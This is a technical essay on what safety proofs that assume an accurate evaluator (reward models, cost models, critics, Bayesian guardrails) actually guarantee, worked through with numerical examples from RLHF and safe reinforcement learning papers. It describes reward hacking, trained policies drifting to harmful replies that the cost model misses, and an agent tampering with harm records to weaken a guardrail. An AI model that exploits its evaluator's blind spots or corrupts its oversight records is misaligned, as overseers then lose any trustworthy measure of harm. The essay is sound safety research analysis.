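# What safety guarantees conditional on evaluator accuracy are actually worth

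## What a guarantee that assumes an accurate evaluator says

Many proofs in AI safety show that a system's harm or loss stays below some bound if an evaluator's errors stay within a stated margin. The evaluator scores the system's behaviour in place of the standard people care about. It may be a model trained on human judgements, a human judge, or a program that checks answers. The true score is the one the behaviour deserves by the intended standard. Developers use an evaluator because observing the true score is usually difficult or impossible. A conditional guarantee consists of a theorem and a premise about the evaluator's accuracy. The theorem is often a few lines long and beyond dispute, but the premise is an empirical claim in which "accurate" can mean several different things.

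In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 evaluators for robots, which they call verifiers. They define a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate behaviour and returns a score. The judgement may come from a person, a written rule or formal specification, a trained model, or signals inside the robot's own control model. Across these families, they found that the easier to obtain and more frequent the verdicts are, the less a high score reveals about the task.

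Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method for training language models to do what people want, relies on trained evaluators. The language model is a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its outputs or actions. Developers first train it to imitate good replies, which produces the reference policy. People then compare pairs of its replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, an evaluator that scores how good a reply is. The reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer. In the standard formula, the probability that they prefer one reply to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the scores of its replies, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

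A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) follows an earlier method, Safe RLHF, in using a separate cost model, an evaluator that scores how harmful a reply is. The policy is then trained to maximize reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. Safe reinforcement learning in general has this form, including for robots and other agents that act over many steps. For those agents, the evaluator is often a critic, a learned estimate of the total future reward or cost that follows an action.

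Optimisation raises an evaluator's score by any means that works, including taking advantage of the evaluator's errors. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a small grid world in which an agent should move a box upwards, but one cell at the bottom gives a spurious bonus of 5. The agent gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing that cell, which moves the box down. An exploit is a behaviour like this one, which scores well with the evaluator and badly by the true score. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation finds exploits and the true score falls.

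### An evaluator that is accurate on every input

The simplest conditional guarantee concerns a choice from a set of options. Write T(y) for the true score of option y and S(y) for the evaluator's score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. The worst-case error, the largest gap between evaluator score and true score over all possible inputs, is then at most e. Let b be the best option by the true score, and let c be the option that the evaluator ranks highest. Three inequalities hold:

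- T(c) ≥ S(c) − e, because the evaluator overrates c by at most e;
- S(c) ≥ S(b), because c has the highest evaluator score;
- S(b) ≥ T(b) − e, because the evaluator underrates b by at most e.

Together they give T(c) ≥ T(b) − 2e. So the regret, the true score of the best available option minus the true score of the chosen one, is at most 2e.

Improving the factor of 2 requires a further premise. With e = 0.05, let the best option have a true score of 0.80 and an evaluator score of 0.75, and let a worse option have a true score of 0.71 and an evaluator score of 0.76. Both evaluator scores are within 0.05 of the true scores, but the worse option is chosen, and the regret is 0.09. Lowering both of the worse option's scores by the same amount, just under 0.01, brings the regret arbitrarily close to 0.10.

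The bound does not depend on the number of options or on how hard a designer searches them. This is the result's main appeal for safety work, where the worry is that strong optimisation will find exploits, because an evaluator with a small worst-case error has no serious exploits to find. The bound must still be small to be useful. If scores run from 0 to 1, regret can never exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out once e reaches 0.5.

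The proof uses the evaluator's accuracy at only two options, b and c. But nobody can identify them beforehand, because b depends on the unobserved true score and c depends on the evaluator's errors. So the premise has to cover every option that might turn out to be b or c.

Opryshko and colleagues use the same argument to protect a learning agent from reward hacking. Whenever the agent receives new experience, their method forecasts two policies, one trained with that experience and one without it. A frozen evaluator, which combines a reward model with a critic, estimates the total reward each policy would earn. The agent learns from the experience only if including it does not lower the estimate. They assume that the estimate is within ε of the true expected total for every policy in a class that contains both forecasts. Under this assumption, accepting the experience can lower the true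 expected total by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, and the method never rejects an improvement larger than 2ε. They expect the real loss to be smaller because the same evaluator scores both policies from the same starting points, so many of its errors cancel. They also write that a small ε "is not guaranteed in general".

### Average error and ranking accuracy

Developers cannot compare the evaluator's score with the true score on every possible reply, but they can estimate the average gap, or average squared gap, over inputs drawn from a specified distribution. For example, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its expected squared error over replies from the reference policy. Standard training on those replies can reduce this error. Such an average cannot be used as e in the 2e bound, which requires the error to be at most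 e on every reply.

An evaluator might score 1,000 options between 0 and 1 and be exactly right on 999 of them, whose true scores range from 0.5 to 0.9. The remaining option has a true score of 0, but the evaluator gives it 1. The average error and the average squared error across all the options are both 0.001. Yet a system that picks the option with the highest evaluator score will always pick the overrated one, and its regret will be 0.9. Using 0.001 as e would wrongly imply a regret of at most 0.002.

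Both figures are correct, but for different distributions. A random draw picks the overrated option once in 1,000 times, whereas the maximising system always picks it, so the average error over the system's own choices is 1. The ratio between those two frequencies is a coverage coefficient, which limits how far average error can grow when the policy changes. Weaker selection picks the overrated option less often. Suppose the system draws N options at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest evaluator score, a method known as best-of-N. It returns the overrated option about 1% of the time when N is 10, 10% when N is 100, and 63% when N is 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can suffer from reward hacking at large N because more draws are more likely to include rare replies that the reward model scores inaccurately.

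A low average error can make an evaluator look better than it is, even when nothing is optimising against it. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) describes John Finley's experimental tornado forecasts of 1884, which were correct 96.6% of the time. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Similarly, an evaluator that never flags anything has a very low average error when harm is rare.

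Benchmarks for reward models mostly report a third quantity, ranking accuracy, which is the share of output pairs that the evaluator orders correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over a stated distribution of pairs and warns that a figure from benchmark pairs may mislead when the policy being trained produces very different outputs. Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between outputs, so a disastrous mistake counts the same as a trivial one. In the example, the evaluator misorders only the 999 pairs that include the overrated option, out of 499,500 pairs in total, so its ranking accuracy is 99.8%.

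| Kind of accuracy | Value in the 1,000-option example | Largest regret it allows, before the cap at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Average error over random draws | 0.001 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 |
| Ranking accuracy | 99.8% | 0.002 × 499,500 = 999 |

All of these bounds are vacuous, as they should be when the actual regret is 0.9, but only the worst-case error looks alarming before the calculation. The bound from average error holds because regret cannot exceed the sum of the evaluator's errors over all the options. Viola's bound from ranking accuracy puts the worst regret at (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2, where K is the number of options and A is the ranking accuracy. With 1,000 options, a single misplaced pair makes this bound vacuous. For example, if the best option has a true score of 1, all the others have true scores close to 0, and the evaluator swaps the top two, the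 regret is close to 1. Even with five options per task, keeping the average regret within 0.05 requires a ranking accuracy of 99.5%.

Correlation, another common way to report agreement, also guarantees less as the number of options grows. With fifteen options, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing about the choice within each task. RewardBench 2, a benchmark meant to help developers choose a reward model, reports a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Viola calculates that with that many candidates, any correlation below 0.987 guarantees nothing.

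These results describe the worst evaluator consistent with a reported figure, and an ordinary evaluator may do much better. Viola shows that if the evaluator's errors are small, independent random noise, the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as the square of their size. A vacuous guarantee means that the reported figure cannot rule out a bad choice, which is not evidence that the choice was bad.

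Measured losses can still be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had the language model GPT-5 score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the reply with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. Most of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good replies, which doesn't help choose between replies to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked the same model to compare two replies directly, the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs. These losses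 arose because the judge often failed to distinguish between replies, not because replies exploited its flaws, so they don't measure what an optimiser could do to the judge.

### Why researchers prove conditional guarantees

Researchers who prove such theorems know that the premise may fail, but they reply that every safety argument has premises and that a proof makes them explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should carry quantitative safety guarantees relative to an explicit mathematical model of the world. It answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that any strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Testing, for example, assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. The paper notes that developers in other safety-critical industries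 have to state the assumptions behind a risk estimate, so regulators can challenge them. A proof that outsiders can check also reduces how much the parties need to trust one another.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies a system trained to estimate probabilities as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would from the same data. The system also acts as a guardrail, predicting the harm that releasing an answer would cause and withholding the answer if the predicted harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them. The other is the factor by which training can increase that share. Safety here is relative to the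 ideal reasoner's probabilities, and the paper explicitly leaves open whether the data are rich enough for even that reasoner to recognise the relevant hazards. A sceptic can therefore accept the proof and still dispute either quantity or whether the data are rich enough.

A conditional argument can also guide research before anyone can complete it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe after training by debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. One premise is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions people actually judge. Another is that the systems do not hold back good strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet, and they use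 the sketch to identify the most important missing evidence. On a smaller scale, researchers can use the bound of Opryshko and colleagues to focus their work on the errors of the reward model and the critic, because those errors determine ε.

The case for stating the premise that an evaluator is accurate is stronger than the case for relying on it. The guarantee's practical value depends on that premise being easier to check than the conclusion. Accuracy on every input includes accuracy on exploits that nobody has discovered, which may be as hard to establish as safety itself. Opryshko and colleagues give an example of their own premise failing, in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to collect boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model has already learned to value the boosts, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply, and their safeguard will let the exploit through.

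### The running case

An invented example can quantify the gap between an assumption and the evidence for it. The example is modeled on the safety test that Chittepu and colleagues apply after training. They hold back part of the data, have the trained model reply to the held-out prompts, and score the replies with the cost model. From these scores they compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and they release the model only if the bound is low enough. Otherwise the procedure returns "no solution found". The test limits the probability of releasing a model whose average cost is too high, as scored by the cost model. The stated confidence therefore accounts for sampling error but not for the cost model's own errors.

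In the running case, a developer starts from a reference policy and trains an assistant against an evaluator that either flags a reply as harmful or lets it pass. A safety test on the assistant's replies shows, with 95% confidence, that the evaluator flags at most 1% of them. Separately, people labelled 1,000 replies from the reference policy, and the evaluator's output matched every label. We assume that every reply is either harmful or not, and that the labels are correct. How harmful can the assistant be?

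The evaluator either flags a harmful reply or misses it, so

share of replies that are harmful ≤ share that the evaluator flags + share that are harmful and unflagged.

The safety test limits the first term on the right to 1%. If the evaluator is wrong on at most a fraction e of the assistant's replies, the second term is at most e. So, with 95% confidence, at most 1% + e of the replies are harmful. This guarantee is conditional on the evaluator's error rate, but it requires less than accuracy on every input, because e is now an average over the assistant's replies.

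The answer would be 1% if e were zero, but the 1,000 labelled replies don't prove that it is. An evaluator with an error rate above zero can still make no mistakes on a sample, and this sample came from the reference policy, whereas e concerns the assistant's replies. If training has led the assistant to a kind of harmful reply that the evaluator misses and the reference policy almost never writes, both measurements could have come out exactly as they did even with nearly all of the assistant's replies harmful. The answer therefore lies between 1% and 100%, depending on what else the developer can establish about e.

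## Finding which accuracy the proof assumes

The running case has an explicit term for the evaluator's error. Many published theorems have no such term, so readers have to work out where the evaluator's accuracy comes in. It can help to ask what quantity the theorem bounds, what measures it, and which inputs it is averaged over. The numbered assumptions answer these questions only in part, because authors can also answer them through definitions. If they define a harmful reply as one that their cost model scores as harmful, the cost model cannot be wrong by that definition, and the proof needs no assumption about its accuracy.

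Chittepu and colleagues make this choice in High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), whose safety test is the model for the running case. HC-RLHF combines the cost constraint of Safe RLHF with a general framework for algorithms that limit the probability of bad behaviour.

### The methods that HC-RLHF combines

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, began with the requirement that no reply to any prompt may have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this for every reply, so they limited the average cost instead. An average lets harmless replies offset harmful ones. If 80% of a model's replies have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 15, the average is −1, and the model meets a limit of zero even though the cost model scores a fifth of its replies as harmful. For this reason, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a follow-up to HC-RLHF also led by Chittepu,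 constrains the whole distribution of costs.

To train their cost model, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label each reply as harmful or harmless and also choose the more harmful of two replies. The comparisons train the model to assign a higher cost to the more harmful reply. The labels push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it, making zero the boundary between the two.

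The general framework comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, who call it Seldonian after a fictional character. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is at most zero when the behaviour is acceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(solution returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

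where the randomness comes from the data.

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades while limiting the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. They also used it to adjust insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes without making low blood sugar more common. In both cases they could calculate the undesirable behaviour from recorded grades or simulated blood sugar. HC-RLHF replaces these measurements with a trained model's scores. The mathematics is unaffected, because the framework lets users choose any statistic they can compute from data and defines g as its expected value. It leaves users to judge whether that statistic captures the harm people care about.

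### What the HC-RLHF theorem proves

HC-RLHF needs a trained reward model, a trained cost model and a set of prompts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train a candidate model on the first set to maximise reward, subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus K standard deviations must stay at or below a threshold τ.
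3. Run the safety test already described on the candidate's replies to the held-out prompts. Release the candidate if the upper confidence bound U on its average cost is at most τ, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The bound in the third step comes from Student's t-test. For m replies with average cost c and standard deviation s, it is U = c + t × s/√m, where t depends on δ and m. The main experiments use 4,000 replies and δ = 0.1, so t is about 1.28 and the bound is only 0.02 standard deviations above the average.

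The constraint in the second step is much stricter because training tries many versions of the model on the same prompts, and some will by luck look safer than they are. Chittepu and colleagues therefore set K to four times the t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the held-out set. For a batch of 128 replies, K is about 0.5, roughly 25 times the margin in the held-out test. The stricter constraint makes a candidate more likely to pass, but the guarantee depends entirely on the held-out test.

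The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure does not return a model whose average cost is above τ. This holds because the procedure fails only if the candidate's average cost is above τ while U is at or below τ. U is then lower than the average it should exceed, which happens with probability at most δ if U is a valid confidence bound.

The average is taken over the candidate's own replies, which is a strength because a developer who tested the reference policy instead would learn little about the model after training. But the cost model scores those replies, and the proof treats its score as the quantity of interest. Chittepu and colleagues show that the scores are unbiased estimates of g, meaning that the average score in a sample is an unbiased estimate of the average score in general, so the proof covers only sampling error.

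### Conditions outside the numbered assumption

The theorem's one numbered assumption, that the estimates follow a normal distribution, is the least worrying of its conditions. Averages over thousands of replies are usually close to normal, although Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Chittepu and colleagues show how to replace the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs lie within a known range. With 4,000 replies and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.7% of that range. If costs run from −20 to 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the margin rises from 0.10 with the t-test to 0.68, which a developer may be able to accept.

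In the discussion after the proof, Chittepu and colleagues note a more serious condition, which is that prompts must have the same distribution in training and deployment. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and 6 on harmful ones. If 10% of prompts are harmful, the average is −1.2 and the model passes with τ = 0. If the share rises to 30%, the average becomes 0.4, so the model fails even though neither it nor the cost model has changed.

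The guarantee also depends on what a cost of zero means. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons. They left out the Safe RLHF terms that use harmfulness labels because they thought those terms artificially inflated and deflated costs. A comparison depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to the cost of every reply would fit the comparisons equally well but could make a passing model fail. The comparisons therefore do not tie a threshold of zero to any particular amount of harm. The same is true of the stricter thresholds in one of their experiments, where the HC-RLHF model met all five thresholds from 0 to −12 and the Safe RLHF model failed the strictest two.

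Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that labels may not fix the problem if the training also includes comparisons. A prompt with k replies has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. In the paper's example with five replies, the comparisons push a harmless reply's score above zero. Pandit and colleagues recommend training on labels alone.

"No solution found" also counts as safe by definition, because the procedure has released nothing. In practice, the developer may go back to the base model, which may be worse than the rejected candidate. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, people judged 53% of the base model's replies to the evaluation prompts to be harmful.

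Because the theorem counts every refusal as a success, δ limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe model, not the probability that a released model is unsafe. Suppose a training method always produces candidates whose average cost is just above the threshold. The safety test would reject about 90% of them, and the theorem would hold with δ = 0.1, yet every released model would be unsafe.

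### What the validation measured

Chittepu and colleagues checked the theorem by running HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 training prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They evaluated the resulting models on a large held-out dataset and found no failures.

At 95% confidence, zero failures in 30 trials rules out only failure rates above about 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. Even this calculation treats the trials as independent, although they drew on the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test stopping a bad model.

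More trials would not have revealed errors in the cost model, because a failure meant an average cost above zero on that same kind of score. A cost model that scored every reply −1 would have produced the same perfect record. The experiment supports the statistical part of the argument, which already had a proof.

Comparisons by another language model provide some evidence from outside this loop. Chittepu and colleagues call these GPT-4 evaluations, but the judge was the smaller gpt-4o-mini. On 100 unseen prompts, with models built on Llama 3.2, the judge rated the HC-RLHF reply as more harmless 46 times and the Safe RLHF reply 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Models built on Qwen 2.5 gave a similar result, with 49 wins for HC-RLHF, 33 losses and 18 ties. HC-RLHF's advantage over the models before reinforcement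 learning was much clearer, with 85 wins and 7 losses for Llama.

If HC-RLHF had only taught the models to exploit the cost model, a different judge would have had little reason to prefer their replies, so the comparisons make this worst case less likely. They don't measure how much harm remains, because a model can be less harmful than its rival and still be very harmful. The judge was also instructed that a reply that was already safe should aim to be more helpful, so the harmlessness results may partly reflect helpfulness.

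### The missing term

A guarantee about true harm needs one more term. Let h be the true harm of a reply and c its cost score, measured on the same scale. For any reply, h = c + (h − c). Averaging both sides over the final policy's replies gives

average true harm = average cost score + average of (h − c).

The safety test shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that the average cost score is at most U. It follows, with the same confidence, that

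average true harm ≤ U + the evaluator's expected underestimate on the final policy.

The last term, the cost model's expected underestimate of harm on the final policy's replies, is the missing premise. Because only underestimates count, a cost model that exaggerates harm everywhere may be very inaccurate without weakening the safety claim. Because the term is about the final policy, a low error on the reference policy cannot simply take its place. Testing more replies would not reduce the expected underestimate, although going from 4,000 to 400,000 held-out prompts would cut the t-test margin to a tenth.

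For HC-RLHF, a developer would first have to convert the cost scores to a scale with a definite meaning, such as the probability that people would call a reply harmful. Safe RLHF is closer to this because of its labels, but its cost models misclassified between 4% and 15% of test replies across the three rounds of training. For their final figures, Dai and colleagues had people label the replies directly instead of relying on those scores. After the third round, people judged 2.45% of the replies on the evaluation set harmful.

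Pandit and colleagues show in experiments how large the missing term can be. They prove that the best policy under their training objective exceeds the cost limit by at most a small amount if the penalty for exceeding it is large enough. The cost is again a trained model's score, and the result also assumes that training finds the best policy. They then had experts check replies to 1,000 prompts. The experts found 56 unsafe replies among the 898 that the cost model had passed from the policy trained against it.

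The cost model flagged 102 of the 1,000 replies, so by its verdicts alone, at most 10.2% would be unsafe. Adding the 56 unsafe replies it missed raises the limit to 15.8%. The cost model from Safe RLHF missed only 13 unsafe replies in the same set but flagged 770, so its limit is 78.3%. A stricter evaluator can therefore give a developer a weaker guarantee.

In the running case, the cost score is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 for an unflagged one, and U is 1%. The expected underestimate is the share of replies that are harmful and unflagged, minus the share that are harmless and flagged (the false alarms). Ignoring the false alarms gives the bound stated when the case was introduced.

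It is also useful to write the bound in terms of the evaluator's miss rate q, the fraction of the assistant's harmful replies that it fails to flag. If H is the share of all replies that are harmful, the evaluator correctly flags a share (1 − q)H. This cannot exceed the 1% that it flags in total, so, with 95% confidence,

H ≤ 1% / (1 − q).

| Miss rate on the assistant's harmful replies | Largest share of replies that can be harmful |
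|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

An evaluator that misses half of the harmful replies still supports a useful guarantee, as long as the developer knows that the miss rate, q, is no higher than that. Estimating q requires correct labels for the assistant's own harmful replies. Training tends to increase q because it doesn't penalize the harmful replies that the evaluator misses.

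### A bound on true harm that depends on the prior

Some theorems bound true harm and state what the evaluator must get right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the risk of a proposed action and blocks it if the risk is too high. The guardrail starts with a set of theories about the world. Each theory predicts what the system will observe and gives a probability that the action will cause harm. Each also has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as observations arrive.

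Averaging over the theories could hide a warning from a correct theory with little weight. The guardrail therefore uses the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible. To select them, it ranks the theories by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

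true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.

The proof tracks the weight of the true theory over time. Since that theory generates the observations, the expected value of the inverse of its weight never increases. The probability that the inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, which is enough to keep it among the plausible theories. The observations do not have to be independent. When they are, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove that a single cautious theory is eventually sufficient, but they do not calculate how many observations this takes.

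The proof's central assumption is that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. To choose a valid α, the developer also needs to know how far above zero that weight is. In the paper's experiment, an agent chooses between ten slot-machine arms, and a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode. There are 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards, so a 5% failure probability requires α to be below about 0.00005. Very low values of α made the guardrail reject almost every action, while high values usually made it underestimate the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

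Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but it also leaves less prior probability for each. With equal weights, doubling the number of theories halves the permitted α, and the guardrail has to account for more far-fetched warnings. A developer can therefore make the premise more plausible only by accepting a more cautious, and perhaps less useful, system.

If the true theory has no prior weight, no positive α satisfies the condition, and the theorem gives no protection. Suppose every theory in the collection gives an action a 1% probability of harm, while the true probability is 50%. The guardrail will report 1% however much data it receives, because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of zero. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the weights never settle. A coin is fair, but the only two theories with any weight give it equal biases in opposite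 directions. As the tosses accumulate, nearly all the weight shifts from one theory to the other and back, infinitely often.

They also note that when the data are independent and the true theory is not among the candidates, the weights can concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. These are the theories that predict the observations best overall, and they can still be badly wrong about a rare kind of harm.

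Bengio, Cohen and colleagues state the condition in their introduction, and Bengio summarises it as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He and his coauthors list the need for one theory that correctly describes everything as an open problem, and suggest looking for bounds that require only partial explanations. In more recent work on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues avoid the condition by measuring harm with their ideal reasoner's own probabilities, much as HC-RLHF avoids assuming that its cost model is right.

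Even a prior that includes the truth may not be enough if the system records harm incorrectly. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system will record it. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If α is low enough, the guardrail will probably keep both and use the more cautious one, so it could block a first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harm under the true theory. Once the records are wrong, the theory about records fits the observations better, and the true theory loses weight.

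The theorem also assumes exact Bayesian calculations, which were possible with 1,024 theories. A practical guardrail would have to approximate these calculations with a neural network, whose mistakes would add another error term to the bound. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave open how to correct for those mistakes, and how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

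## Turning a critic's error into a cost bound in safe reinforcement learning

In the running case, an evaluator judges one finished reply at a time. When an agent acts over many steps, its critic has to estimate future costs. Several theorems in safe reinforcement learning use the error in these estimates to bound the agent's total cost. Putting numbers into the theorems shows how accurate the critic has to be.

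Most of these theorems concern constrained Markov decision processes, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes as the field's prevalent framework. At each step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and a cost and moves to a new state. As in Safe RLHF, the agent maximises reward under a cost limit, here a budget for its expected total cost. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 at every step in which it touches an obstacle and have a budget of 10. The budget limits an average over many runs, so it suits tolerable harms better than irreversible ones. The survey gives the example of a robot's torque limit, where a single violation can cause permanent damage.

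Researchers usually discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by g^t, where g is slightly below 1. With g = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted cost of 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 100 for g = 0.99.

The same factor multiplies an evaluator's error. Suppose the assistant in the running case writes a long series of replies, each harmful reply costs 1, and the bound of 1% + e holds at every position. With g = 0.99, the expected total cost is at most 1 + 100e.

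### How ProSh enforces a cost budget

A shield is a filter between the policy and the environment that replaces unsafe actions. Many shields need a model of the environment. For example, the shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) predicts the next state, adds a margin for uncertainty and blocks actions that fall below that margin. The paper then relates the model's prediction error to the agent's average cost per step.

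*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduced ProSh, a shield that relies on a critic instead of a model and changes the probabilities of actions instead of just forbidding some of them. In the paper's example, the budget is 0.5 and the best policy takes a risky action half of the time, which makes its expected cost equal to the budget. A conventional shield would block the risky action and lose the reward.

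ProSh gives the agent a risk budget, which is the expected discounted cost it may still incur. A backup critic estimates the lowest total cost that the agent could achieve after each possible action. Each step then works as follows:

1. The main policy proposes a probability for each action and a share of risk to go with it.
2. The shield raises any share that is lower than the critic's estimate for that action.
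3. If the average share is over budget, the shield mixes in the backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost. With an average share of 12, a backup action at 4 and a budget of 10, it would choose the backup action 25% of the time (ignoring discounting). If even the backup action is over budget, the shield always chooses it.
4. After the action, the new budget is the chosen share, minus the critic's estimate for that action, plus its estimate of the lowest cost from the new state.

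If the critic is exact, the two estimates in the last step differ on average by the cost the agent has just incurred, so using them to update the budget deducts that cost on average.

### How a small error becomes a large cost

Let D be the critic's worst-case error, the largest gap between its estimate and the true lowest achievable cost over all states and actions. Theorem 1 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues states that

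expected total cost ≤ starting budget + 2D/(1 − g),

provided that the starting budget is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest cost from the initial state.

In the proof, each of the two estimates can be wrong by up to D, so together they can leave out up to 2D of a step's cost. This can happen at every step, so the discounted sum of the omitted costs is at most 2D(1 + g + g² + …), or 2D/(1 − g).

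An agent with only one state and two actions can come very close to this limit. Suppose the harmless action costs 0 and the harmful one costs 0.1. The lowest achievable total is 0 if the agent starts with the harmless action and 0.1 if it starts with the harmful one, because it could act harmlessly from then on. A critic that estimates 0.05 for both actions has D = 0.05. The shield cannot distinguish between them, so an agent with a starting budget of 0.05 can choose the harmful action at every step. With g = 0.99, its total cost is 10, and the theorem's limit is 10.05. A single choice loses at most twice the evaluator's worst-case error, but here the agent can incur that loss at every step.

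Errors that are the same everywhere do much less damage. If the critic underestimated every cost by 0.05, it would still rank the actions correctly, and the total could exceed the budget by only 0.05. The theorem has to allow for the worst pattern of errors because D gives only their size.

| Critic's worst-case error D | Added cost with g = 0.99 | Added cost with g = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 1 |
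| 0.025 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |

With a budget of 10 and g = 0.99, an error of 0.05 doubles the permitted cost. An error of 0.5 adds 100 to it. If no step costs more than 1, an agent can't incur more than 100 in total, so the bound is vacuous. Yet an error of 0.5 is only 0.5% of the range of possible totals, and a critic that accurate would look excellent by most standards.

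The formula understates the effect of a longer horizon, because D is likely to grow when the critic predicts larger totals. Suppose D is always 0.1% of the largest possible total. With g = 0.99, D is 0.1 and the added cost is 20. With g = 0.995, D is 0.2 and the added cost is 80, so halving 1 − g quadruples the added cost.

A developer could compensate for the critic's error by starting the agent with a smaller budget, and ProSh has a setting for this. But if g = 0.995 and the true limit is 10, compensating for an error of 0.025 would reduce the starting budget to zero.

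### What ProSh's experiments measured

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmarks. In two of them, a running or hopping robot has to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. In the other four, a point robot or a car has to circle an area without leaving it or reach a goal without touching hazards. Each step has a cost of 1 if the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The cost budget was 5 for the two goal tasks and 10 for the rest. They trained each algorithm three times per task, with different random seeds.

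ProSh stayed within the budget throughout training on both speed tasks, and after a few steps on both circling tasks. On the goal task with the point robot, the paper classes every algorithm as unsafe except PPO-Saute, an earlier method that earned very little reward there. But the paper also describes ProSh's average cost on that task as moving below the limit. On the goal task with the car, ProSh's average cost was within the budget, but the average plus one standard deviation across runs exceeded it. PPO-Saute was consistently safe and usually earned less reward than ProSh, though on the hopping task it earned the most of any algorithm.

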